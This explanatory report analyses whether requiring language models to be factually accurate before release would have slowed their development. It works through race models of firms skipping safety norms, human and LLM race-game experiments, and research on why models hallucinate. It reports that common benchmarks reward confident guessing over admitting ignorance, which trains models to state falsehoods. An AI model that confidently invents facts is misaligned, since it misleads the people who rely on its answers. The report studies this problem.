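# Would a factual accuracy requirement before release have slowed the development of large language models?

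## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Large language models are the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI opened to the public in November 2022. They write fluent text on almost any subject, but they sometimes invent facts and state them with complete confidence. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), three researchers at Teesside University in England, suggested that the technology could hardly have developed as fast as it did if companies had been required to fix this fault before release. As an illustration, they put the speedup from skipping such a precaution at a factor of about four.

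### The passage and its history

The suggestion takes up a few sentences in a paper by Bova and colleagues, which is mainly about how governments should pay regulators in "regulatory markets". In these markets, governments set safety targets and AI companies must hire private regulators to show that they meet the targets. The paper uses a mathematical model of companies racing to bring a new AI capability to market. Each company either follows safety norms (the precautions that people expect of a developer before release) or ignores them. The model's results depend heavily on two numbers. The setback risk is the probability that a company that always skips precautions suffers a disaster and loses its gains. The speed advantage is how many times faster a company moves when it skips precautions, so a value of 1 means it gains no speed.

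In Section 4.4, the authors ask readers to consult their own beliefs about the risk of disaster and the speed advantage, and use language models as a "purely illustrative" example. They say the risk might be high if people used the models widely to generate misinformation, "although perhaps not above 50%". They also find the actual pace of development hard to imagine if companies could not have deployed their models "until they no longer confidently generate fake information in response to a query". They then suppose that the risk and the speed advantage follow bell curves centred on 50% and 4 respectively. Most of that probability falls outside what they call the dilemma zone, where everyone would be better off if all companies were safe but competition selects unsafe development. They conclude that regulation would mainly bring "overregulation", slowing companies down where society would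 prefer them to take the risk.

Bova and colleagues present no data for either number. They give the centre of each curve but not its width, and their introduction describes both quantities as highly uncertain. A value of 4 is also rather high for their paper, which uses 1.5 in its worked diagrams of company behaviour and averages over values from 1 to 5 in its welfare calculations.

The example also isn't the paper's considered view of language models. In the next paragraph, the paper concedes that the calculation leaves out harm to people outside the companies, and it names misinformation as a harm that companies are unlikely to pay for. Misinformation is the only risk in the example, so the finding of overregulation depends on this omission. Once the paper adds large outside harms to the model (it mentions a fifth of the benefit to society of having the new capabilities as soon as possible),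 regulatory markets do significantly better.

The example remains almost word for word in section 4.4 of the peer-reviewed version, *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), published in the *Journal of Physics: Complexity* in May 2024. The sample model is now GPT-4 instead of GPT-3, and "auditing ecosystems" have replaced regulatory markets. The 50% and the factor of 4 are unchanged, and the paper still gives no measurement for them. The section now ends by suggesting that governments may find stronger reasons to pay for auditing as they learn more about the risks, whereas the preprint ended by suggesting that a regulatory market seems unnecessary where the risks are small beside the benefits of having AI sooner.

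### How developers make a language model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes development in stages. Developers first collect and clean an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they feed this text to a neural network, a web of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, or "weights". A language model is trained largely to predict the next word, and each time it predicts badly, the training procedure adjusts the weights a little. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a broad range of information but not yet how to behave like an assistant.

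Post-training teaches the model how to respond to users. For ChatGPT, human trainers wrote sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them (OpenAI, 2022). Trainers then ranked several answers to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI used these rankings to train a second model to score answers, and used the scores to train the chatbot to give answers like those people had ranked highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In discussing the claim, this report uses "development" to mean both research and training of this sort.

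### Why fluent text can be false

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. MIT Technology Review (2022) described one on the day ChatGPT came out. OpenAI's John Schulman had asked ChatGPT about image generators, and its answer wrongly described DALL-E, OpenAI's own generator, as a type called a GAN. When he replied that he had read it was a diffusion model, a different type, ChatGPT corrected its answer. This method of correction works only if the user can already spot the mistake.

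The causes lie partly in pre-training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start from the fact that some things in text follow a pattern and others don't. Spelling does, so models seldom misspell. Birthdays don't. A model that has met somebody's birthday once, or never, has little to distinguish the true date from the 364 others that would look just as natural in the sentence. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces errors even if every sentence in the training data is true. Their argument compares writing with sorting: a model that reliably produces valid statements could also serve to tell valid statements from invalid ones, so where the sorting is hard the writing must go wrong too. In rough form,

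error rate in writing ≳ 2 × error rate in sorting,

where the sorting test is an even mix of valid statements and errors. One consequence is easy to state. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Post-training could in principle teach the model to say that it doesn't know, which is called abstention. But most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A blind guess at a birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Developers who tune their models to do well on these tests are tuning them to guess. When Kalai and colleagues asked one leading model for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

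OpenAI gave further reasons in 2022 why the fault was hard to fix. During reinforcement learning, the company had no source of truth for checking answers. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered correctly. Human demonstrations also mislead the model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned, but trainers can only rely on their own knowledge.

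An accuracy requirement is a rule that nobody may release a language model until it is factually reliable to a stated standard. How hard it is to meet depends on how the rule treats abstention, because a model that always answers "I don't know" never hallucinates. Bova and colleagues wrote of models that *confidently* generate fake information, which a model can avoid by declining to answer. In a 2023 interview with the software company Salesforce, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that developers can get a model never to say anything it isn't completely sure of, but that it then loses the "magic" that people like. He had a commercial interest in saying so.

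### What counts as release

Release, or deployment, means making a model available to people outside the company that built it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" that people used through a web page, while the model stayed on machines it controlled. OpenAI had earlier offered GPT-3 through a programming interface, which lets other businesses send queries to a model from their own software, usually for a fee. A developer can also publish a model's weights for anyone to download, as BigScience, a research community of more than 1,000 people, did with BLOOM. A developer can later withdraw a web page or an interface, but it can't recall weights that other people have copied.

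At the closed end, nobody outside the developer has access, and outsiders may not know that the model exists. Solaiman's examples include Gopher, a language model from Google's sister company DeepMind, which the public knew about but could not use. DeepMind could still study it. An accuracy requirement as Bova and colleagues phrase it would not cover such internal use, because their condition applies to deployment.

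### Three questions in one sentence

The 2023 passage goes from a restriction on *deploying* models to the pace of *developing* them in a single sentence, with no argument connecting the two. It helps to ask separately whether the requirement would have delayed products, whether it would have slowed development, and whether it would have applied to one company or all of them.

A strict standard would almost certainly have delayed products. Daniela Amodei, the president of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, told Fortune (2023) that she didn't think any model at the time was free of hallucination, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists false statements among the failings of current systems. If the standard had prohibited invented facts and had not let models pass by declining to answer, companies would still have been waiting to release products more than three years after ChatGPT's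 launch. A looser standard might have delayed them by a few months, or not at all.

Delaying a model's release does not necessarily slow development. ChatGPT grew out of the GPT-3.5 series of models, which according to OpenAI finished training in early 2022. A rule against releasing inaccurate models would not have stopped that training run, because it ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public. The rule might have affected later models if their development depended on the revenue, investors or user feedback that a release brings in. OpenAI gave user feedback as its reason for launching the ChatGPT preview.

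The effect of a requirement depends on which companies must comply. If only one company has to wait, its rivals take its customers and the field may hardly slow down. The whole field might move later or more slowly if every company has to wait, though none would fall behind the others. The model uses the factor of four for both situations. It measures how far a company that skips precautions outpaces a careful competitor, and it also sets the length of the race, which takes a quarter of the time if the winner has skipped them. The remark about "the pace of development we have seen" concerns the whole industry, but a company could gain a great deal on its rivals by rushing out a product even if the industry's research gained very little. Bova and colleagues also assume that high-quality regulators affect all companies equally, and they warn that this assumption fails if countries set different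 requirements.

### A fixed delay and a slower rate

"Slowing down" can mean a fixed delay, which moves every later date back by the same amount, or a slower rate, which makes each step take longer, so the total delay keeps growing. The made-up timeline below shows both for a developer that would otherwise finish a new generation of its model every year, with entries in years from the start.

| Generation | No requirement | Fixed delay of 2 years | Each step takes 1.5 times as long | Each step takes 4 times as long |
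|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 7.5 | 20 |

After one generation, the two-year delay has set the developer back much more than the moderately slower rate has. The two are equal after four generations, and from the fifth the slower rate sets the developer back more. The last column applies the factor of four to every step, which puts the developer fifteen years behind after five generations.

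A speed advantage means a faster rate of development. A condition on release seems at first to cause only a fixed delay, because researchers can work on the next model while the finished one waits to pass. Products would then come out later, but development would keep to its timetable. The delay might even shrink because of an overhang, a stock of unused hardware, money and methods that builds up during a wait and allows faster progress afterwards. Concluding that the requirement would slow the rate of development takes a further assumption, for instance that each new generation needs further accuracy work that holds up everything else, or that research would be short of money without income from products.

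People can disagree about the claim in several ways. One view, the intuition behind the 2023 passage, is that the requirement would have stifled progress. Another is that research would have continued in private and only the public would have waited. A third is that work on reliability would itself have been progress, and here Bova and colleagues acknowledge an ongoing dispute about whether it makes sense to separate AI safety from capabilities at all. A fourth is that slower progress would have been desirable. This is in the spirit of the 2023 open letter for a pause on giant AI experiments, which Bova et al. discuss at the start of the journal version. Anyone who favours an accuracy requirement for that reason is assuming that the 2023 passage is right about its effect.

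## How race models use the speed advantage

The factor of four is a value of s, a quantity in a mathematical model that Bova and colleagues adapted from earlier work. Han, Pereira and colleagues built the original model in *To regulate or not* (2019) because data on competition in AI were hard to get. They wanted to work out in theory when companies would skip safety steps, and when everyone would be better off if they didn't. The model is small enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows how much the 2023 verdict depends on the value of s.

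### The race step by step

Two companies are trying to reach the same goal in AI, which takes W rounds of careful work. The first to reach it wins a large prize, B, and if both reach it together they split the prize. In each round they also share a much smaller income, b, from selling intermediate products.

In each round, a company can follow safety norms, which reduces its payoff by c, or skip them and move s times as fast. A company that always follows the norms needs W rounds to finish the race, while one that always skips them needs only W/s. Han and colleagues' worked example of a short race uses W = 100 and s = 1.5, so a company that always skips the norms finishes in about 67 rounds.

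A company that always skips precautions faces a setback risk, p_r, of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. A company that skips them half the time faces half that risk, and a safe company faces none. In each round, someone may also discover that a company is being careless, and its products then earn nothing for that round.

Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, so they don't assume that managers calculate the best strategy. They model a population of 100 companies that race in pairs, tend to copy competitors that earn more, and occasionally try a strategy at random. Competition "selects" unsafe development if this copying leads most companies to adopt it and stick with it. Real players may behave differently, and experiments such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) study this.

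### When caution pays, and when it survives competition

In a race that will end soon, the prize is so large that b and c hardly matter. Leaving them out, a company's average earnings per round depend only on its own behaviour and its rival's:

| | Rival is always safe | Rival always skips precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Company is always safe | B/2W | 0 |
| Company always skips precautions | (1 − p_r) × sB/W | (1 − p_r) × sB/2W |

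Two safe companies finish together after W rounds and take half the prize each. When a safe company races a careless one, the careless company finishes first, in W/s rounds, and takes the whole prize if it avoids disaster, while the safe company gets nothing. Two careless companies also finish together, but sooner, and each keeps its half only if it avoids disaster.

Suppose first that everybody behaves in the same way. An industry in which all companies are safe earns more than one in which all are careless if

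B/2W > (1 − p_r) × sB/2W.

Dividing both sides by B/2W leaves 1 > (1 − p_r) × s, which rearranges to

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Whether companies will actually be safe is a separate matter, because each of them can gain by being careless while its rival is careful. Copying favours safety if a safe company earns more, on average, against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or careless. (Game theorists call this risk dominance.) Adding up each row of the table gives the condition

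B/2W + 0 > (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + sB/2W).

The bracket on the right comes to 3sB/2W, so competition selects safety if

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

The 3 appears because a careless company can take the whole prize from a safe rival, which is worth twice as much as sharing it. Han and colleagues also added companies that start out safe and then copy their rival's last move, but this did not change either threshold.

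In their 2023 preprint, Bova and colleagues write these conditions differently, in terms of p, the probability of *avoiding* disaster, and they print the inequality signs the wrong way round. Everyone gains from caution when p is below 1/s, but the preprint has p above 1/s.

The dilemma zone lies between the two thresholds, which at s = 1.5 are setback risks of 33% and 78%. Below 33%, the companies do better if they all skip precautions, and competition leads them to do so. Above 78%, they do better if they are all safe, and competition leads them to be safe without a rule. A rule that forces every company to be safe improves the outcome only when the risk is between the two thresholds.

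At s = 4 the dilemma zone runs from 75% to 92%. The 50% setback risk from the 2023 example falls well below that zone, so a rule would leave the companies worse off. With a speed advantage of 1.5, the same risk falls inside the zone, and the rule would leave them better off. The result changes at s = 2, where 1 − 1/s is exactly 50%. Competition selects careless development on both sides of that point, but above it the companies do better than they would under a rule. The example therefore gives the same result whether the true factor is three or five, but a different one if the factor is 1.5.

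Real industries have more than two competitors. Han and colleagues find that adding companies doesn't change the lower threshold but raises the upper one, to 94% for five companies at s = 1.5. The upper threshold rises because a larger group is more likely to include at least one careless company, which then wins.

### Turning months into a speed advantage

The speed advantage, s, is a ratio of two lengths of time, so it can be calculated from a schedule. Suppose a new generation of a language model takes 24 months to build and the required checks add six months. The careful developer takes 30 months and the careless one takes 24, so s = 30/24 = 1.25. For s to reach 4, the careful developer would have to spend six years on checks after two years of building. The table applies the race model's two thresholds to several such schedules.

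| Months of checks after 24 months of building | s | Everyone gains from caution if the risk is above | Competition selects caution if the risk is above | Position at a risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.125 | 11% | 70% | Dilemma zone |
| 6 | 1.25 | 20% | 73% | Dilemma zone |
| 12 | 1.5 | 33% | 78% | Dilemma zone |
| 24 | 2 | 50% | 83% | On the border |
| 72 | 4 | 75% | 92% | Better if all skip |

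The third column, 1 − 1/s, is the share of the careful developer's schedule taken up by precautions. For example, 6 months out of 30 is 20%, and 72 out of 96 is 75%. In a short race, caution benefits the industry as a whole if the probability of disaster is larger than this share.

The factor of four implies that a careful company would have spent three-quarters of its time making its language model reliable. This could be true for products, because the ratio has no upper limit if no model can meet the standard. But if a company could meet the standard in months, which is how long most pre-release checks on record have taken, the ratio is much closer to one.

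These figures also assume that developers finish checking one model before they start on the next. If a careful developer instead trains the next generation during six months of checks, its releases come out after 30, 54 and 78 months, compared with 24, 48 and 72 for a careless rival. The ratio is 1.25 for the first generation, 1.125 for the second, about 1.08 for the third and 1.025 by the tenth. Even with six years of checks, the tenth generation would take only 1.3 times as long, at 312 months against 240. If the checks delay only the release and training continues as before, the speed advantage *in development* is 1. The careful developer needs enough staff and chips to do both jobs at once, however, and some of the slowdown returns if the accuracy work takes researchers away from training.

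Something odd happens to the model as s gets close to 1. The lower threshold falls towards zero, as it should, since precautions that cost no time are worth taking against almost any risk. But the upper threshold falls only to 67%, because a company that is ahead by a single day still takes the entire prize. Competition would therefore go on selecting careless development at a 50% risk, even though carelessness no longer brought the goal any closer. (If the two speeds were exactly equal, the companies would tie and safety would win at any risk at all. Han and colleagues exclude this case by taking s to be greater than 1.)

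This odd case fairly describes an accuracy requirement that lets research continue while a release waits. Such a requirement would barely slow development, but a company that followed it alone would keep reaching the market second. At a 50% risk, the model then implies that the rule should apply to everyone, which is the opposite of what Bova and colleagues concluded from it.

The value of a lead of a few months depends on the market. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) replaces the all-or-nothing prize with a contest in which each month of lead improves a lab's odds. In its main scenario, a lab that is one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with one third in an even race. By the same formula, a six-month lead multiplies a lab's odds against any one rival by about 1.6. A company would still feel pressure to release without waiting,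 but much less than in a race where any lead is decisive.

### Testing the 2023 example

The missing widths of the two bell curves matter less than the centre that Bova and colleagues chose for the speed advantage, s, even though their claim is about where most of the probability lies. With s fixed at 4, less than 1% of the probability falls in the dilemma zone if the curve for the risk has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and about 11% does if the standard deviation is 25 points. Most of it lies outside the zone in both cases, as they claim. With s fixed at 1.25, the value for six months of checks, the same two curves put about 99% and 71% of the probability inside the zone.

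The meaning of "disaster" is less clear. In the model, it means that a company loses all its gains, but in the example it seems to mean that people use language models widely to generate misinformation. These are different events, since a company whose chatbot spreads falsehoods may well keep its customers and its lead. The ambiguity can favour the paper's conclusion. If the chance of losing everything were only 10%, skipping the checks would be the better strategy even at s = 1.25, where the threshold is 20%.

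The effect of speed also depends on what counts as winning. Bova and colleagues define the winner as the first company to bring a new capability to market, so in their example the release of a language model ends the race. It is at least as natural to see a chatbot as one of the intermediate products that companies sell along the way. Han and colleagues model that situation with a goal so distant that income from each round matters more than the final prize. Speed then doesn't affect the comparison between a safe industry and a careless one, because two equally fast companies split the same market however fast they both are. With their standard values (a market worth 4 per round and a safety cost of 1), and no chance that carelessness is discovered, two safe companies earn 4/2 − 1 = 1 each and two careless ones earn 2 each, before allowing for disasters. Safe companies therefore earn more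 on average when the risk of disaster is above 50%, whatever the value of s. In such a race the factor of four would not affect whether a rule was worth having, and the 50% risk in the example would be exactly at the threshold.

The weakest step is assuming that the whole industry gains as much speed as one company would. The table of earnings uses the same s for both, but the two values can differ. A company that releases first may speed up because it wins customers, investors and staff that would otherwise have gone to its rival, and those gains cancel out when everyone releases early. Suppose a company moves four times as fast if it alone skips the checks, but the industry moves only 1.2 times as fast if all companies skip them. The same algebra then gives a dilemma zone from 17% to 89%, and the 50% risk is well inside it. Whether a rule for all companies would do harm depends on the industry's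 figure.

Han and colleagues hold the length of the race, W, fixed in their model. They note this as a limitation, because W might increase if unsafe behaviour came to light or the public lost trust in AI. Either would reduce the time a company gained by skipping precautions.

Bova and colleagues add qualifications in a footnote, where they consider the popular view that getting AI capabilities earlier makes them riskier. If that view is right, s and p_r tend to be high together, and because the dilemma zone slopes upwards, much more of the probability falls inside it. They also report the opposing view that safety work is better targeted when the capabilities are close, so the risk may stay about the same.

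Their other qualification, harm to outsiders worth a fifth of the benefits, widens the range of cases in which regulation helps, but in the simplified table above it would not justify an accuracy requirement at exactly 50% and s = 4. A careless industry there earns twice as much as a safe one (half the chance of keeping the prize, at four times the speed), and still earns at least 1.2 times as much after subtracting the harm. The harm does raise the speed advantage at which regulation stops helping, from s = 2 to 2.5 if outsiders suffer only when there is a disaster, and to about 3.3 if every careless release hurts them, which is closer to how invented facts cause damage.

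### What "overregulation" means here

Bova and colleagues use "overregulation" in a narrow sense. They define what society prefers as whatever gives AI companies the highest total earnings. Harm to people who act on false answers, and benefits to people who would have had a chatbot sooner, count only through their effect on those earnings. Overregulation is the earnings lost when regulators deter or punish companies in cases where the total would be higher if every company skipped precautions.

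In the paper's main scenario, a good regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and holds it to half the speed of a safe one. Private regulators receive a government payment, which they lose if they fail to catch a company that is behaving unsafely. Where the risk is low and the speed advantage is high, companies behave unsafely despite the regulators, who keep losing the payment until most of them stop investing in good detection. The market for regulation therefore does little damage where regulation isn't needed. A government regulator that always investigates thoroughly does far more damage there, because it has no similar reason to stop. An accuracy requirement for every release would resemble that government regulator, so if the factor of four were right, the paper's argument would be stronger against such a requirement than against the regulatory markets it assesses.

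### Whether other models measure the cost of safety

Later work with the same model does not measure the speed advantage either. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) calls it a free parameter and runs simulations with values from 1 to 5. The paper finds that unsafe behaviour becomes much less common when a few companies have many more competitive ties than the rest, so the dilemma zone also depends partly on who competes with whom. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) states that regulators would need to know the risk and the speed beforehand to punish unsafe behaviour only where it does harm, and that the data for this are lacking. It proposes instead that companies choose whether to make a binding promise to be safe, and face punishment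 only if they break it.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about competition. Gan credits Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2016) with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. That paper is also a theoretical model, and it assumes how far safety precautions set a team back. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made a related case in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) summarises the argument, a company that cuts its testing to release sooner improves its own prospects at its competitors' expense, and they respond by cutting theirs. All of them end up with less safety than they wanted and in much the same relative positions. The argument holds whether testing takes a week or a year, so it doesn't show how much time anyone saved.

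Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence, systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. With more companies in the race, the industry puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and the danger rises. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, the model also implies that a company that credibly commits to caution can get its rivals to slow down. The model assumes that resources a company uses for speed cannot also be used for safety. If work on accuracy also made models more capable, that assumption would be at least partly wrong for accuracy.

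Gan's paper compares two timelines that differ by a factor of about 3.8, but they provide only weak support for the factor of four. The paper follows three labs from the point at which AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point at which it surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months if the labs race and 69 if they follow a common rule that serves their joint interest. Gan took the 18 months, along with a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed, from another group's scenario, and he describes his figures as illustrations, not estimates. His rule also limits research directly, by capping the share of computing power that labs devote to it, whereas an accuracy requirement limits release. To stretch the period to 69 months, the cap has to be extreme, with all three labs cutting research to 0.06% of their computing power. If a lab halves its research from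 50% of its computing power to 25%, the period lengthens only to 22.1 months, a ratio of about 1.2, because computing power keeps growing and the slower lab has more of it by the time it reaches the later stages.

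## Experiments on skipping safety under competition

The race models assume that companies copy whatever earns more. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who helped build the original race model, tested part of that assumption by having people play the race for money. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. About a quarter dropped out or failed a comprehension test, and the main analysis covers 338 players.

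### How the game worked

Each player took the role of a company racing one rival for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players simultaneously chose SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE moved a company forward 1 step, and UNSAFE moved it 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

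Players also earned a few points in each round:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

If company A plays Safe and company B plays Unsafe, they divide a market worth 4 points in proportion to their speeds of 1 and 1.5, so A receives 1.6 points and B receives 2.4. A then loses 1 point for its precautions, which leaves it with 0.6 points and half a step behind B.

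Playing Unsafe therefore earns more points in any single round, whatever the rival does. At the end, though, a winner who has played Unsafe may lose everything to a setback. As in the race model, this risk is proportional to the share of rounds played Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han set its maximum at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups of players. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played Unsafe in three rounds out of nine faced a risk of 20%. Losers faced no risk and kept their points from the rounds.

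Over nine rounds, two players who are always Safe earn 59 points each. Two who are always Unsafe can expect about 61 each if the maximum risk is 10%, but only 27 if it is 60% and 7 if it is 90%. At the two higher risk levels, both players do better if both are careful. But a lead of half a step wins the whole prize, so against a rival who is always Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe just once in nine rounds raises their expected earnings from 59 points to about 99, even when the maximum risk is 90%.

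### The planned tests

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the experiment, filing their predictions before collecting any data. They expected players to be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected a player's taste for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe.

The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. Their choice of gamble barely predicted how they would race.

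After seeing how these players behaved, the researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10%. Its players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, significantly more often than those in the other two groups. (One caption in the paper reverses this comparison.) However, South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group, and the difference in Unsafe choices is no longer statistically significant in regressions that allow for nationality and the pairing of players.

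People facing a possible 90% risk still picked an option labelled UNSAFE more than half the time, though pressing buttons at random would have produced that choice half the time. Their behaviour differs from what the theory predicts. In Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model of this game, the standard settings make nearly everyone Unsafe when the maximum risk is 10% or 60% and Safe when it is 90%. The model resembles the real players only at settings where its simulated players respond weakly to payoffs and often try something at random. The researchers chose those settings because they fitted the data, so the resemblance is only a weak test of the model.

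### What the players seemed to react to

After the planned tests were unsuccessful, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards, examining what had happened just before a player chose Unsafe. Exploratory analysis like this is a good way to find ideas but a poor way to confirm them, because someone who looks at enough patterns will find a few that arose by chance.

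The table gives their results as multipliers on the odds of an Unsafe choice. For example, a multiplier of 2.3 raises a 50% chance to about 70%. An asterisk marks statistically significant results. The second regression allows the influences to depend on one another, and its figures apply to a player whose own last move, or whose rival's last move, was Safe. The third does the same and also allows each pair to have its own overall tendency to choose Unsafe.

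| What had happened | Simple regression | With interactions | With a level for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move was Unsafe | 2.3* | 1.8* | 1.3 |
| Player was one step further ahead | 1.1 | 0.7* | 0.8 |
| Player's own last move was Unsafe | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5* |
| Player's first move was Unsafe | 1.2 | 1.2 | not included |

The best-supported finding is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. This result is significant in every version of the main regressions, but it narrowly misses significance in the third column, which reports the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered. In that analysis, the strongest predictor was the player's own last move, and players who had just chosen Unsafe tended to switch to Safe.

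The evidence that falling behind makes people careless, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. In the simple regression, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything. The expected effect appears only when the analysis allows for interactions, and only for players who have just played Safe. For them, each step of lead lowers the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048, where the usual limit is 0.05), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the player's first move (p = 0.113). For players who have just played Unsafe, the estimated effect reverses. The effect of a lead is hard to isolate partly because playing Unsafe is how people get ahead, so the leaders include many who were careless from the start. People who opened with Unsafe also went on to choose it more often, but this association is significant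 only when the regression leaves out the later course of the race.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same data and obtained nearly identical coefficients. The team includes both Fernández Domingos and Han, so this confirms the arithmetic but is not an independent replication. The team also trained a program to predict each player's next choice from five facts: both players' last moves, the gap between them, the maximum risk and the round. The program relied most on the rival's last move, but its balanced accuracy was only 54%, compared with 50% for guessing, so these five facts explained little of the players' choices.

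Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the associations as causes, so "drives" in their title is too strong. They also point out that every player had a rival and the same incentive to beat that rival. Without a group that developed its technology alone, the experiment can't show how much of the carelessness was due to competition.

### Hurrying to be first with an answer

An older experiment did have such a group, and it was about accuracy. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) wanted to know whether scientists do worse work when the credit goes to whoever publishes first. They asked students at Arizona State University to guess whether yellow or blue was more common beneath a grid of 25 black tiles, each hiding one of the two colours. A student could open one tile per second and guess at any time. A right answer earned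 a point and a wrong one lost a point.

Some students played alone for 20 minutes. They already had a reason to hurry, because guessing quickly left time for more grids. Others played against the recorded performance of an earlier student, and scored nothing on a grid if that student had already solved it. The students who competed opened fewer tiles before guessing and made more mistakes. Tiokhin and Derex had predicted this, and a journal had reviewed their plan before they began, so the result is stronger evidence than the exploratory findings from the AI race.

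In another version, students had to solve an arithmetic problem before opening each tile, so they could collect information faster by working harder. Tiokhin and Derex found no evidence that competition made them do so, although they call this result inconclusive. If developers behave similarly, a company under pressure may release a model sooner mainly by checking it less, without speeding up its research. Students opening tiles are very different from companies testing language models, but the game does let players answer before they are reasonably sure, which is the choice an accuracy requirement would take away. The equivalent rule in the game would be a minimum number of tiles to open before answering, which Tiokhin and Derex did not test.

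Other studies have found similar effects. *Adaptive Exploration Under Competitive Pressure* reports three studies of a game in which two players learn about the same options while competing to claim the best one. Players adjusted how much they explored according to the pressure from their rival. Fernández Domingos and Han also review experiments on contests, in which people often take greater risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes nearly everything. Few of these experiments include risky choices that both speed a player up and add to the danger over many rounds, as the AI race does.

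Role-play is closer to the real setting but much less controlled. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues report in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) that races were destabilising in an exercise called "Intelligence Rising". Their evidence is the observations of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years, and an exercise designed to explore AI futures may lead players to expect a race.

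### Language models as players

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player race, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but it didn't respond to its rival as people did. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in almost every decision when the maximum risk was low and in almost none when it was high. This matches what would have earned the two players the most combined.

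Pham and colleagues warn against reading such a pattern as strategy without first checking that a model understands the game. Their main check used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven models that played the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. The seven models may have done better, but this check can't establish that.

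The wording of the instructions also had a large effect on the models' choices. In one test with Qwen, the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, and told different stories around the same rules. Some of the stories changed the model's choices when P stood for Safe, but none did when Q stood for Safe. In another test, describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks changed the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to take risks had made almost no difference.

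Pham and colleagues also ran races with more than two players, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. In Han and colleagues' theory, larger groups become more careless, but these races don't test that well, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

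The study is useful to people who build simulations with language models, but it is weak evidence about companies. A model playing against a copy of itself has no money at stake and no customers to lose, and one sentence in its instructions can change its play from careful to reckless. An earlier study with model players, *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), left competition between developers to future research, so it doesn't provide stronger evidence.

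### Speed as a rule of the game

None of these experiments measured how much time a developer saves by skipping safety. Fernández Domingos and Han told all their players that Unsafe was 1.5 times as fast, so their results can't show whether people would take the same risks to move 1.05 or four times as fast.

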